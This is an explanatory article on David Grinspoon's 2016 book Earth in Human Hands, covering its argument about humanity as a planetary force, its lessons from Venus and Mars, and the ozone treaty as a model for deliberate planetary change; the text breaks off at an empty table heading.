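# David Grinspoon's Earth in Human Hands (2016): arguments and reception

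## What is Earth in Human Hands, and how is it built?

*Earth in Human Hands: Shaping Our Planet's Future*, by David Grinspoon, is a popular science book about how humans affect Earth. Grinspoon is an American astrobiologist, a scientist who studies where life can arise and how it changes the planets that host it. Grand Central Publishing published the 544-page book on 6 December 2016. Grinspoon argues that people already run the planet, in a sense, without having meant to, and now have to learn to do it well.

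*We're at the controls on planet Earth, but we're not in control* (2016), an excerpt from the book published in The Washington Post, summarizes its argument. Human activity now changes Earth as powerfully as the forces that build mountains and shape continents, and climate change is the most obvious of many examples. Other species have remade the planet too. Cyanobacteria, microbes that long ago pumped oxygen into the air, poisoned most of the life around them without knowing it. Grinspoon thinks humans are the first geological force that can know what it is doing, and he bases his hope on that. But humans have no means of acting on this knowledge together. He calls this the Anthropocene dilemma: "we have achieved global impact but have no mechanisms for global self-control."

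A Library of Congress post (2025) retells Grinspoon's comparison of humanity to someone who wakes up at the wheel of a truck speeding down a winding road, with everything they love on board and no driving lessons behind them. They can't decline to drive because the truck is already moving. *Planet in Denial* (Salit, 2017), a piece in Brown University's alumni magazine, quotes Grinspoon calling it a delusion to think that people can avoid the responsibility of running the planet in some way. An alert driver can still crash, and Grinspoon claims only that awareness gives people a chance of choosing better.

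### The author and his year at the Library of Congress

Grinspoon, now a senior scientist at the Planetary Science Institute in Tucson, Arizona, studies how the climates of Earth-like planets evolve and what makes such planets fit for life. His field is comparative planetology, the study of planets side by side to learn which physical processes they share and why their histories differ. Ethan Siegel's review for Big Think explains that understanding Earth requires this approach because researchers cannot rerun Earth with one thing changed or survey thousands of Earths as astronomers survey stars. Venus and Mars, which seem to have started out much like Earth, are the closest thing researchers have to repeat experiments.

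The astronomer Carl Sagan worked at Harvard with Grinspoon's father, the psychiatrist Lester Grinspoon, and was a family friend. Centauri Dreams' *SETI in the Anthropocene* (2016) credits Sagan with shaping Grinspoon's boyhood and early career, and Siegel writes that Grinspoon later worked under Sagan's former students. Salit reports that he first did research at Brown in the summer after his freshman year, when he counted Martian rocks for a geologist on the Viking missions, which had put two landers on Mars in 1976.

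Grinspoon researched the book in 2012 and 2013 as the first holder of the Library of Congress's chair in astrobiology, a joint post with NASA. He had free access to Sagan's personal papers there. According to the Library, a librarian also found English translations of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian space pioneer, who also wrote philosophy. Grinspoon hosted talks and panels, including one on the longevity of human civilization, a question that recurs throughout the book.

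Much of this life story went into the book. Eicher's *Book review* (2017), in *Astronomy* magazine, compares reading it to a long dinner with the author, and Siegel estimates that Grinspoon seldom goes more than five pages without mentioning "Uncle Carl". Daily Kos' *Earth in Human Hands* (2016), a prepublication review, mentions anecdotes about almost every scientist whose work comes up and calls the mixture "speculative nonfiction". The label best suits the parts on the far future and other civilizations, where Grinspoon has to reason about things nobody has seen. His tone is chatty throughout. He told the interviewer in Hollywood Soapbox's *Shaping Earth's future with David Grinspoon* that he imagines talking to his reader in a bar, and Salit quotes a line in which greenhouse gas molecules dance like hippies at a Phish concert.

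### Epochs, eons and the end of the Anthropocene

The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the ecologist Eugene Stoermer proposed the word "Anthropocene" in 2000 for the time in which human activity is a main driver of change in the whole Earth system. Geologists voted in 2024 against making it a formal unit of geological time, as Globaïa's *The Anthropocene* records.

Most of the argument about the Anthropocene has been over when it began. Grinspoon (2016), in *A Planet With Brains?*, an essay for NPR, lists three candidates: the time many thousands of years ago when people first altered land and climate on a large scale, the industrial revolution with its carbon dioxide, and the layer of fallout from nuclear tests. In 2016, the scientific committee in charge of the question chose the 1950s, according to Discover's *The Anthropocene's Ancient Origins* (2021). Grinspoon finds all three dates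 interesting as steps by which one primate became a geological force, but he thinks picking one may matter less than recognizing that the change has happened. He would rather ask how long the Anthropocene will last and how it will end.

The question depends on the difference in scale between an epoch and an eon. An epoch is a short unit of geological time, typically some millions of years, and Earth has had many. An eon is the longest unit, and Earth has had four. The dates below are Grinspoon's, except for the age of Earth.

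| Eon | Began | What marks its beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Hadean | about 4.5 billion years ago | Earth forms; debris batters and melts the surface |
| Archean | about 4 billion years ago | conditions settle, and life begins at roughly this time |
| Proterozoic | 2.5 billion years ago | microbes flood the air with oxygen |
| Phanerozoic | 540 million years ago | complex animals and plants appear; this eon continues today |

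Life had a part in each of the last three transitions between eons, and each left the planet permanently different. In *Can Humans Outsmart Extinction?*, a September 2016 essay in Scientific American, Grinspoon suggests that the Anthropocene might open a fifth eon, the "Sapiezoic", but only if it lasts hundreds of millions of years. The Washington Post excerpt describes the alternative as a brief climate spasm that leaves behind a thin layer of rock full of odd plastic objects.

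Grinspoon's question about the end of the Anthropocene goes some way beyond geology. Geologists can look for the start of the Anthropocene in ice and mud and check one another's dates, but they can't do this for an end that hasn't happened. Answering the question takes a forecast and, because the outcome depends on what people do, a decision as well. Grinspoon intends this, but it means that evidence about the past can support his case only indirectly, by showing what planets and species have done before.

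### The eight chapters

Grinspoon calls the first chapter "Listening to the planets". It very probably contains the comparison of Earth with Venus and Mars that Siegel discusses near the start of his review, though reviewers seldom name the chapter they are discussing. The Space Review's *Earth in Human Hands* stresses the practical value of such work, since scientists who set out to explain other worlds ended up with tools for understanding dangers to this one.

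The second chapter is titled "Can a planet be alive?", and an excerpt in Nautilus (2016) opens with the same words. The biologist Lynn Margulis, Sagan's first wife, thought it can. She and the chemist James Lovelock developed the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life and its surroundings form a self-regulating system. As evidence, they pointed out that the climate's temperature, the oxygen in the air and the saltiness of the sea have all stayed within the range that life can bear for hundreds of millions of years, and that living things affect all three.

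Grinspoon develops the idea by comparing young life to a campfire, in a passage that Afflictor's *Perhaps Life Is Something That Happens Not On A Planet* reprints. The first flames go out easily, but past a certain point the fire draws in its own air and keeps itself going. Life may have started on Mars and Venus and died out, while on Earth it took hold. If he is right, it is normal for a living thing to alter the whole planet, and the later chapters rely on that point. He presents it as a possibility, though, and the comparison doesn't specify how much life a planet needs before that life can sustain itself.

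The order of subjects in Eicher's review is the best guide to the third chapter, "Monkey with the world". After Margulis and Gaia, he lists pollution, the Great Pacific Garbage Patch and CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer. All are cases of people doing harm without intending it. Eicher does not say which chapter these subjects come from, and some may belong to the fourth.

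"Planetary changes of the fourth kind" takes its title from Grinspoon's four kinds of planetary change: random, biological, inadvertent and intentional. The fourth is change people make on purpose, and his main example is the treaty that phased out CFCs. The Space Review quotes his advice that people regard themselves as "apprentice planetary engineers". Apprentices should stop doing obvious damage, take the steps they know to be safe, and study the system before trying anything bigger.

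Grinspoon hopes for what he calls "Terra sapiens", or "wise Earth", a planet whose technological species sustains it deliberately. In the Washington Post excerpt, he asks that technology improve the prospects of all life on Earth, humans included. Eicher says the book also considers future ice ages, the brightening sun that will one day make Earth uninhabitable, and life one galactic year (about 225 million years) from now. Eicher mentions these topics before the search for other civilizations, so at least some of them are probably in the fifth chapter.

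The sixth chapter, "Intelligent worlds in the universe", is about SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The subject may look remote from the care of Earth. What connects them is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake presented in 1961, at a meeting of eleven people in Green Bank, West Virginia. In its shortest form it reads

$$N = R \times L$$

where $N$ is the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy at a given time, $R$ is the rate at which new ones appear, and $L$ is the average time for which they last. (Drake split $R$ into six factors, such as the share of stars with planets.) Suppose that one civilization appears every thousand years. If each lasts five hundred years, the galaxy is empty more often than not. If each lasts ten million years, it holds ten thousand of them at once. So whether there is anyone to talk to comes down to longevity, as Grinspoon said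 in a lecture that Seattle Astronomy's *Grinspoon* (2017) reports, and longevity is what he wants to know about the Anthropocene.

It is harder to say what a long-lived civilization would look like from a distance. Centauri Dreams follows the book's account of Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet astronomer who in 1964 ranked civilizations by their use of energy. A Type I civilization uses the energy of a planet, Type II that of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. Astronomers who think this way look for engineering on an enormous scale. Grinspoon objects that Kardashev took endless growth for granted, and calls this the "inevitable expansion fallacy". Microbes in a dish multiply until they run out of food and die off, and a species that keeps multiplying on a finite planet is heading the same way. He reasons that the civilizations that last must be the ones that gave up expansion for its own sake,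 and that they would build nothing so conspicuous. Centauri Dreams concludes that the galaxy could be full of them without our being able to tell their work from nature.

This explanation for the silence is ingenious but hard to test, because an empty galaxy would be just as silent. It also depends on wide agreement among beings who have never met. A single civilization that kept expanding would stand out, and one reader of Centauri Dreams objected in the comments that no guiding principle is likely to hold sway over an advanced civilization for very long. Grinspoon also thinks moving into space plays a large part in long-term survival, so he has to assume that a species can settle other worlds without returning to the growth he warns against.

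The next chapter, "Finding our voice," follows the discussion of SETI. The Space Review describes it as being about active SETI, which means sending messages to other stars as well as listening for them. Anyone who sends a message speaks for the whole planet, but people have no agreed way to decide what to say or whether to say anything.

The last chapter is "Embracing the human planet". Eicher reports that Grinspoon finishes with thoughts on the power of negative thinking and a reminder that people are the eyes of a world and can choose their own future. The phrase resembles the title of the Grateful Dead song "Eyes of the World", whose lyrics Grinspoon quotes in the book, along with those of "Once in a Lifetime" by Talking Heads. In the Washington Post excerpt, Grinspoon similarly warns against "toxic fatalism" and asks readers to stop lamenting how badly people have shaped the planet,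 since in his view they have been more confused and clumsy than wicked.

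## What does the book learn about Earth from Venus and Mars?

Climate scientists build their models using Earth's weather and history, so a model can match Earth's climate for the wrong reasons. Running the same equations on a planet with a very different atmosphere is a harder test. In the PBS interview *David Grinspoon*, Grinspoon calls Venus, Earth and Mars "a trio of sibling worlds". All three are rocky and orbit fairly close to the Sun.

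The test needs decent data. *Venus & Mars* (2025), a chapter of Spencer Weart's history of climate science for the American Institute of Physics, recounts how the head of the US Weather Bureau started a project on planetary atmospheres in 1948, hoping for insights into Earth's weather. Astronomers knew so little about the other planets that the project reached no general conclusions, and most of it ended in 1952. Grinspoon's cases mostly come from later decades, when spacecraft began to reach other planets.

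### A temperature check on three planets

A planet's temperature settles where the planet gives off as much energy as it absorbs. If its air trapped no heat, that temperature would be

$$T = \left[\frac{S(1-A)}{4\sigma}\right]^{1/4}$$

where $T$ is in kelvins (0 °C is about 273 K), $S$ is the power of sunlight per square metre at the planet's distance from the Sun, and $A$ is the share of that light the planet reflects. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant $\sigma$, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ W/m²K⁴, relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. The 4 is there because a planet catches sunlight over a disc but radiates from a whole sphere, which has four times the area. For Earth, 1,361 W/m² less the reflected 30% leaves 953. A quarter of that is 238, which corresponds to 255 K.

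| Planet | Sunlight $S$ (W/m²) | Reflectivity $A$ | Calculated $T$ | Measured surface average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 2,601 | 0.76 | 229 K | about 737 K | about 508 K |
| Earth | 1,361 | 0.30 | 255 K | about 288 K | about 33 K |
| Mars | 586 | 0.25 | 210 K | 210–215 K | 0–5 K |

Venus gets nearly twice as much sunlight as Earth, but its clouds reflect three-quarters of it, so without a greenhouse effect Venus would be colder than Earth. Being close to the Sun therefore cannot by itself explain a surface hot enough to melt lead. The greenhouse effect explains the extra heat. Some gases let most sunlight through but absorb the infrared radiation that the warm ground gives off, so the ground has to get hotter before as much energy escapes to space as comes in. This effect warms Earth by 33 degrees Celsius, which keeps its oceans from freezing. The air of Mars is mostly carbon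 dioxide, like that of Venus, but it is too thin to trap much heat.

### Venus and the greenhouse effect

The reviewer for the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid wrongly traces the theory of the greenhouse effect to scientists trying to explain the heat of Venus. The theory predates their work by more than a century. Joseph Fourier argued in the 1820s that the atmosphere slows Earth's loss of heat. John Tyndall measured the absorption of heat radiation by water vapour and carbon dioxide around 1859, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated how much a change in carbon dioxide would warm or cool Earth. The reviewer may have compressed a more careful account in the book.

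Venus added an extreme case. In 1940 Rupert Wildt estimated that its carbon dioxide could heat the surface to roughly 400 K, above the boiling point of water. Radio astronomers then measured more than 600 K, which seemed impossible. Carl Sagan took up the problem as a doctoral student and in 1960 showed, using tables meant for steam-boiler engineers, that a greenhouse effect could be strong enough. He attributed much of it to water vapour, which Weart recounts was a mistake. In 1967 the Soviet probe Venera 4 found that the air is mostly carbon dioxide, and there is far more of it than astronomers had assumed.

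The larger change was in how scientists thought about climate. Until then most had assumed that simple chemistry keeps a planet's atmosphere stable. In 1969 Andrew Ingersoll added a feedback to his equations, in which warmth evaporates water and the vapour traps more warmth. Past a certain point the equations had no sensible solution, which he took to mean that the planet would change profoundly. In this change, called the runaway greenhouse, the oceans evaporate entirely. Without liquid water, carbon stays in the air instead of ending up in rocks. Venus's air now holds about twice as much carbon as all of Earth's surface reservoirs, including limestone.

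Research on Venus also led scientists to study Earth. James Hansen, later NASA's best-known climate modeller, became interested in the greenhouse effect because he wanted a better explanation of Venus than Sagan's. His work on the planet's sulphur haze strengthened his belief that similar particles from volcanoes and industry affect Earth's climate. The book can fairly claim that research on Venus contributed to climate science, though not that it supplied the greenhouse theory.

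### Did Venus save the ozone layer?

This case matters to Grinspoon because it leads to the treaty on CFCs, his main example of deliberate planetary change. In the lecture that Seattle Astronomy reports, he said that scientists trying to explain Venus's lack of oxygen realized that chlorine destroys oxygen and ozone, and that others then connected this with CFCs. According to Ny Tid, probably no one would have understood the danger in time without planetary science. The link was an old theme of his. MIT Technology Review's *Learning from Venus*, a review of his earlier book on the planet, also mentions it.

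The puzzle on Venus was real. Ultraviolet light splits carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide and oxygen. According to The Conversation's *What Venus has taught us about protecting the ozone layer*, this should turn a few percent of a pure carbon dioxide atmosphere into those gases in under a thousand years. On Venus something evidently puts the pieces back together. Astronomers knew by 1970 that the planet's air contains hydrogen chloride, and from 1971 to 1973 Ronald Prinn at MIT and Michael McElroy's group at Harvard modelled what it might do. Prinn looked at catalytic cycles, in which chlorine drives a reaction and comes out unchanged, ready to start again. The cycle that matters for Earth's ozone is

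$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$
$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

The chlorine atom is back where it began, and an ozone molecule has gone. One atom can repeat this many thousands of times.

But Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, the chemists who discovered the threat from CFCs, started with a question about Earth's atmosphere. Rowland recalls in *Atmospheric Chemistry* that in 1973 he proposed studying what happens to these gases, which had been detected in tiny amounts in ordinary air two years earlier. Molina joined him that year. They deduced that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so the gases drift up to where ultraviolet light can free their chlorine. They published their paper in *Nature* in 1974.

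The Conversation reports that when the two men shared the 1995 Nobel Prize, the Swedish Academy named two contributions they had built on directly, both about Earth. James Lovelock had shown that CFCs had spread through the air worldwide, and Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had worked out that chlorine from the space shuttle's rockets could destroy ozone.

Some evidence does support Grinspoon. McElroy worked on Venus and on Earth's ozone at the same time, and early Venus researchers had noted that chlorine can turn ozone into ordinary oxygen before anyone fully grasped what that meant for Earth. Weart quotes Homer Newell, a former NASA official, who credited research on Venus with raising the suspicion that the shuttle and aerosol sprays could damage ozone. Venus research was therefore part of the background, but the lecture makes its influence look much more direct than it was, and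 Rowland and Molina would very probably have reached their conclusion without it.

Knowledge of Earth's atmosphere later helped explain Venus's. In 1982, years after the CFC discovery, *Science* published *Catalytic Processes in the Atmospheres of Earth and Venus*. The paper attributes the survival of Venus's carbon dioxide partly to chlorine oxides, which are catalysts in both atmospheres.

### Martian dust and nuclear winter

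When the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars in 1971, a dust storm covered the whole planet. The dust absorbed sunlight high in the atmosphere, which warmed the air there by tens of degrees and let less light reach the ground. The warming apparently strengthened the winds that kept the dust aloft, so scientists were able to observe a feedback as it changed a planet's climate.

The Space Review reports that the book describes how the resulting models were applied to Mars, then to the death of the dinosaurs, and then to nuclear war. Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Researchers then had to explain how one impact could kill animals on the far side of the world, and dust blocking the Sun was an obvious candidate. Brian Toon and James Pollack, who had worked on Martian dust with Sagan, were among those who calculated the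 effects of the dust.

They joined Richard Turco, Thomas Ackerman and Sagan in writing the 1983 nuclear winter paper, called TTAPS after the authors' initials. It considered smoke from burning cities as well as dust. In its main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in the middle of continents fell to between −15 and −25 °C. The evidence that studying Mars contributed to this work is much stronger than the evidence linking Venus to ozone research, because the same people applied the same methods to Martian dust storms and then to nuclear winter. The historian Dagomar Degroot also discusses Martian dust storms and nuclear winter in a 2025 book about how the solar system has shaped human history (Planetary Radio, 2025).

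The TTAPS model was crude, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air with no winds and no oceans to supply heat. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model in 1986 and found milder cooling, closer to a nuclear autumn. Later models, which better represented how sunlight heats soot and lifts it higher, made the danger look serious again. In 2007 Alan Robock, Toon and others calculated that five million tonnes of soot from a war between India and Pakistan would cool the world by more than 1 °C, with the effect lasting for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine could kill more than two billion people after a large war between those countries, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

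The main dispute now is about how much soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a burning city in 2018 and found that most of the soot stayed too low to last, so the climate hardly changed. Other researchers object that the simulated city had too little to burn. Martian storms gave scientists a way to calculate what particles do once they are high in an atmosphere, but they can't show how much soot would get there, and the number of people at risk depends on that amount.

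### How Mars led to Gaia

In the 1960s NASA asked Lovelock and several other scientists how to detect life on Mars. Lovelock suggested analyzing the planet's air. Oxygen reacts readily with minerals, so Earth's would soon disappear if plants and microbes didn't keep renewing it. An atmosphere so far from chemical equilibrium (the state in which its gases have finished reacting) is a sign of life. Telescopes had found almost no oxygen on Mars and no other sign of disequilibrium. Lovelock concluded, to his colleagues' dismay, that there was no point in looking for life there. The method would miss a few microbes deep underground, but it works well for life plentiful enough to affect the air.

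The Gaia hypothesis grew out of this contrast. If living things determine what is in the air, and the air determines how warm the planet is, then life influences its own climate. In the 1970s, Lovelock and Margulis went further and argued that the system regulates itself. Biologists such as Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins objected that natural selection acts on competing organisms, and nothing in it would lead them to keep a planet habitable.

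Lovelock and Andrew Watson answered in 1983 with Daisyworld, a model planet with only black and white daisies, warmed by a slowly brightening sun. While the planet is cool, black daisies do better because they absorb heat, and as they spread they warm the planet. As the sun brightens, white daisies gain the advantage and reflect more light, which raises $A$ in the temperature formula. The temperature stays fairly steady over a long period without any foresight by the daisies. The model shows that a planet can regulate itself this way, but not whether Earth does.

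One episode in the book's history of Earth is awkward for the Gaia hypothesis. According to The Space Review, oxygen from early microbes destroyed the methane that had kept Earth warm, and the planet froze over. In Seattle Astronomy's account of the lecture, volcanic carbon dioxide ended the freeze, so life did not repair the climate it had upset. The comparison with Mars supports Gaia's more modest claim, that life profoundly changes a planet's air, but the claim that life also keeps the planet comfortable needs other evidence.

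### Did Venus lose an ocean?

In his 2016 essay for Scientific American, Grinspoon writes that a few billion years from now Earth's oceans will "boil away like Venus's did billions of years ago". He states the loss as a fact, but a paper he co-authored that year was much more careful.

*Was Venus the First Habitable World of our Solar System?* (Way, Del Genio and colleagues, 2016) simulated an early Venus with a shallow ocean (equal to 310 metres of water over the whole surface) and air like modern Earth's. The average temperature was 11 °C under the sunlight of 2.9 billion years ago and only 15 °C under the much stronger sunlight of 715 million years ago. It stayed mild because Venus turns so slowly that thick cloud builds up on the side facing the Sun and reflects the light. When the team sped the rotation up to one turn every 16 Earth days, the average rose to 56 °C. A follow-up paper,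 *Venusian Habitable Climate Scenarios* (Way and Del Genio, 2020), extended the possible habitable period to nearly three billion years.

All of these simulations begin with an ocean already in place. In *Day-night cloud asymmetry prevents early oceans on Venus but not on Earth*, Turbet, Bolmont and colleagues (2021) asked whether one could have formed. Young planets are hot, so the team began with all the water as steam. The steam absorbed sunlight and prevented clouds from forming on the day side. Clouds formed instead on the night side, where they trapped heat and had no sunlight to reflect. For rain to fill an ocean on Venus, global average sunlight had to drop to about 325 W/m², but the planet has never received less than about 500. On Earth, sunlight had to be no higher than about 312 W/m². Earth receives 340 today, so its oceans could form only because the young Sun was fainter.

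The best-known physical evidence doesn't settle whether Venus ever had an ocean. Ordinary hydrogen escapes to space more easily than deuterium, its heavier form, so a planet that has lost a lot of water should have extra deuterium. Venus has roughly 150 times Earth's proportion. But the water may have escaped as steam without ever forming a sea, or comets and volcanoes may have kept supplying small amounts of water. Grinspoon had questioned the simple interpretation of the deuterium in papers of 1987 and 1993, which makes the unqualified statement in his essay more surprising.

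Constantinou, Shorttle and Rimmer (2024), in *A dry Venusian interior constrained by atmospheric chemistry*, conclude that Venus never had oceans. Chemical reactions constantly destroy water, carbon dioxide and carbonyl sulphide in its atmosphere. To keep the atmosphere steady, volcanoes must replace these gases in the same proportions, which means the volcanic gas can be at most 6% water. The authors infer that the planet's interior is dry, whereas a planet that had cooled quickly enough to form oceans should have kept much of its water inside. The argument holds only if the atmosphere is steady and volcanoes replenish it, and nobody has yet sampled the gas from a Venusian volcano.

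On balance, the evidence has moved against an ocean on Venus since Grinspoon's book came out, but nobody has ruled one out. Garcia, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of Venus' thermal history, crustal evolution, and core dynamics*, modelled the planet from core to atmosphere. In every history that matched Venus today, the mantle still held at least one Earth ocean's worth of water. That is hard to reconcile with a dry interior, though it doesn't prove there was ever a sea on the surface. *Carbon Cycle Imbalances on Arid Terrestrial Planets with Implications for Venus* (2026) suggests that Venus may have started with too little water for rain and rivers to remove carbon dioxide fast enough to keep the climate mild. *What the Solar System Can Teach Us About Rocky Exoplanets* (2026) still treats the meaning of the deuterium as unresolved.

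NASA's DAVINCI mission could help. Its probe is to fall through Venus's atmosphere for an hour, measuring gases and photographing Alpha Regio, a highland that may be an ancient continent. Silica-rich rocks there would be interesting because continents on Earth need water to form. In June 2026, NASA tested the camera system from a helicopter over Utah and found that it could distinguish such rocks from iron-rich ones. NASA (2026) reports that an engineering model of the probe had passed a heat test by late September. *Discesa agli inferi per DaVinci* (Guglielmo, 2026) puts the maximum test temperature at 465 °C.

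Funding is the greater threat to DAVINCI. The White House tried to cancel the mission in its 2026 budget request, but Congress gave it $99 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. In March 2026 the team was aiming to launch in December 2030 and descend in January 2033, according to Kuthunur (2026) in *NASA's ambitious 'decade of Venus' exploration may bank on 1 probe*. A month later the White House left DAVINCI out of its 2027 request. In *84 NASA missions at risk under new proposal*, Stahl (2026) interprets this as a second attempt to cancel the mission.

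### How far the comparison carries

Even a firm answer about Venus would not apply directly to Earth. In the late 1970s Michael Hart calculated that Earth had narrowly missed both a runaway greenhouse and permanent ice. His model rested on untested assumptions, and later work found a much wider margin. Weart writes that a runaway like the one proposed for Venus is scarcely possible on Earth, even if people burn all the available fossil fuel. Although Venus is good evidence that carbon dioxide can heat a planet enormously, it is of little use for predicting how hot Earth will be in 2100.

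Three planets also make a very small sample, and they differ in many ways at once. For instance, Taylor and Grinspoon (2009) ask whether the chance formation of Earth's large Moon helped make Earth develop differently from Venus. With only one Venus and one Earth, it is hard to separate the Moon's influence from that of distance from the Sun, rotation or initial water supply. Comparison works best on physical processes that researchers can put into equations and check on more than one planet, such as the heating of dusty air. It is much weaker on questions about a planet's whole history, including what will become of Earth.

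## Why does the book call humanity a planetary force, and what should that force do?

Comparing Earth with other planets can't reveal where it is heading, so Grinspoon also searches Earth's past for planetary forces, meaning anything, alive or not, that has changed the whole planet. Humans qualify because they release around a hundred times as much carbon dioxide each year as all the world's volcanoes. Grinspoon sorts planetary changes by their causes to work out how humans differ from earlier planetary forces.

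### Four kinds of planetary change

Random change comes from physical events that life does not help cause. The standard example is the asteroid that hit Earth 66 million years ago and killed off all the dinosaurs except birds. Globaïa's account of the scheme also includes supervolcanoes and drifting continents.

Living things cause biological change without knowing it, as cyanobacteria did after evolving photosynthesis that splits water and releases oxygen. Grinspoon dates the rise in oxygen to 2.5 billion years ago and Globaïa to 2.4 billion. Recent estimates put its start between about 2.46 and 2.43 billion years ago, and Simon Poulton and colleagues argued in 2021 that oxygen did not remain in the atmosphere permanently until about 200 million years later.

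Global warming is the main example of inadvertent change. Globaïa retells the book's comparison with drivers on a highway, each solving the local problem of getting from A to B. None of them is trying to warm the planet, and in that respect they resemble the cyanobacteria. But drivers can learn the combined effect of billions of journeys and could in principle agree to travel some other way, which no bacterium could do. That capacity separates inadvertent change from biological change. The Space Review mentions a second difference, the unprecedented speed at which people are changing the planet.

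Change becomes intentional once people know their effect on the planet and set out to alter it. People damaged the ozone layer by accident and are mending it on purpose, so one problem can move from one class of change to another.

With most other problems, people are still stuck in the Anthropocene dilemma, which Grinspoon described in a 2017 talk as "global influence without global control" (quoted in Stewart Brand's summary for Long Now Talks). In an interview, *Planetary Stewardship in the Anthropocene* (Holland, 2018), he traces the dilemma to old habits. During the Holocene, the mild period of the past 11,700 years, people became very good at adapting to one local environment after another. They treated the world as infinite, which was reasonable while there was always more forest over the next mountain.

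In an NPR essay, Grinspoon explains the danger in terms of feedback. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when more energy lets people build more machines, which use more energy. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Human influence became global before there was any global negative feedback to limit it. Grinspoon thinks awareness could provide that feedback, because people who notice a problem can act to fix it.

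Awareness of climate change has not been enough to stop it. Scientists were clearly warning governments about carbon dioxide by the late 1980s, yet more than half of all the carbon dioxide people have ever released from fossil fuels has been released since 1990. Individual drivers still don't intend to change the climate, but ignorance no longer explains the emissions. Grinspoon's hope therefore depends less on awareness than on whether people can act together on what they know.

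### The Montreal Protocol as an existence proof

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required a full phase-out and gave poorer countries extra time and money to comply. In the lecture that Seattle Astronomy reports, Grinspoon recalled that some people had called the danger a hoax and that opponents had produced "science" of their own. He called the treaty's success an "existence proof" that people can change course on this scale. The term comes from mathematics, where one example can prove that something is possible.

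The World Meteorological Organization (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, about 27% less than the 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million. A year later, the hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026). An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that encloses cold air over Antarctica, caused the larger hole. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) reports that it was shallower than other large ones.

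Weather can easily hide the trend in any one year. Scientists at both US agencies still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century. In 2022, a UN-backed scientific panel expected ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

Ozone recovers slowly because the two most common CFCs last in the air for roughly 50 and 100 years. Grinspoon told his audience that the delay comes from the reactions that make new ozone, which he said take 50 to 100 years, but sunlight makes ozone all the time.

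He also told Holland that the repair was working, "not without some wrinkles". He may have been thinking of a report that spring by Stephen Montzka and colleagues, who found that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years despite the ban. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Monitoring stations made that correction possible, but the World Meteorological Organization warns that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

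Another problem is leaks of chemicals that manufacturers use as raw materials. The protocol largely exempts these chemicals because factories are supposed to use them up. Together with debris from spacecraft, the leaks could delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s, according to research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Wang (2026) explains in a report for Xinhua that some substitutes for CFCs also turned out to be greenhouse gases, with thousands of times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. A 2016 amendment now requires countries to cut them too.

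### Why warming is harder

Grinspoon grants that global warming will in some ways be "inherently harder" to fix. One reason is the number of emitters. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments could regulate the gases at the factory. Carbon dioxide comes from more than a billion vehicles, as well as power stations, furnaces, boilers and cleared forests, and fossil fuels still supply around four-fifths of the world's energy.

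Substitutes for CFCs were also fairly cheap, and CFC manufacturers could profit by selling the replacements. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if it acted alone. By contrast, a country that cuts carbon dioxide pays the full cost while most of the benefit goes to other countries, which tempts each government to wait for the others. The Montreal Protocol also restricts trade with countries that stay out. The Paris climate agreement has no such penalty, and the United States left it for the second time in January 2026.

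Solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper since the book came out, so the cost of substitutes is now a weaker objection. Steel, cement and long flights are still difficult to decarbonize. Even if emissions stopped, some of the carbon dioxide already released would stay in the air for many thousands of years, whereas ozone builds up again once the chlorine has gone.

The ozone treaty also worked by making people stop doing something, not by putting ozone back into the stratosphere. The treaty is good evidence that people can agree to stop a global harm, but we can learn little from it about whether they could manage a planet's climate, which is what Grinspoon eventually has in mind.

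### An eon of thought

The Sapiezoic would differ from the four earlier eons in that thought would become part of how the planet works. Only a Terra Sapiens could sustain that. In the interview with Holland, Grinspoon describes Terra Sapiens as a state in which people think on a planetary scale as second nature.

The idea builds on the Gaia hypothesis. In Space.com's *Q&A with Astrobiologist David Grinspoon*, he compares technological intelligence with early life, which had to take hold before it could become a lasting part of how Earth works. He developed the comparison in a 2022 paper with the astrophysicist Adam Frank and the physicist Sara Walker. They call present-day civilization an "immature technosphere". Today's technosphere wears down the natural systems it depends on. As Globaïa explains, a technosphere matures when its activities help to maintain those systems.

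The Sapiezoic must last as long as an eon, which is a demanding requirement. Three hundred million years is about a thousand times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, and mammal species typically last about a million years, so one species could hardly meet it alone. A succession of species, or of whatever people turn into, would have to keep the planet in good order and pass on the knowledge of how to do it. Nobody alive can know whether the Sapiezoic has begun, and Grinspoon calls the name "hopeful" and "aspirational".

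### The work ahead

Grinspoon's essays for NPR and Scientific American arrange the tasks by how soon people will need to deal with them.

| Timescale | Source of the threat | Task |
|---|---|---|
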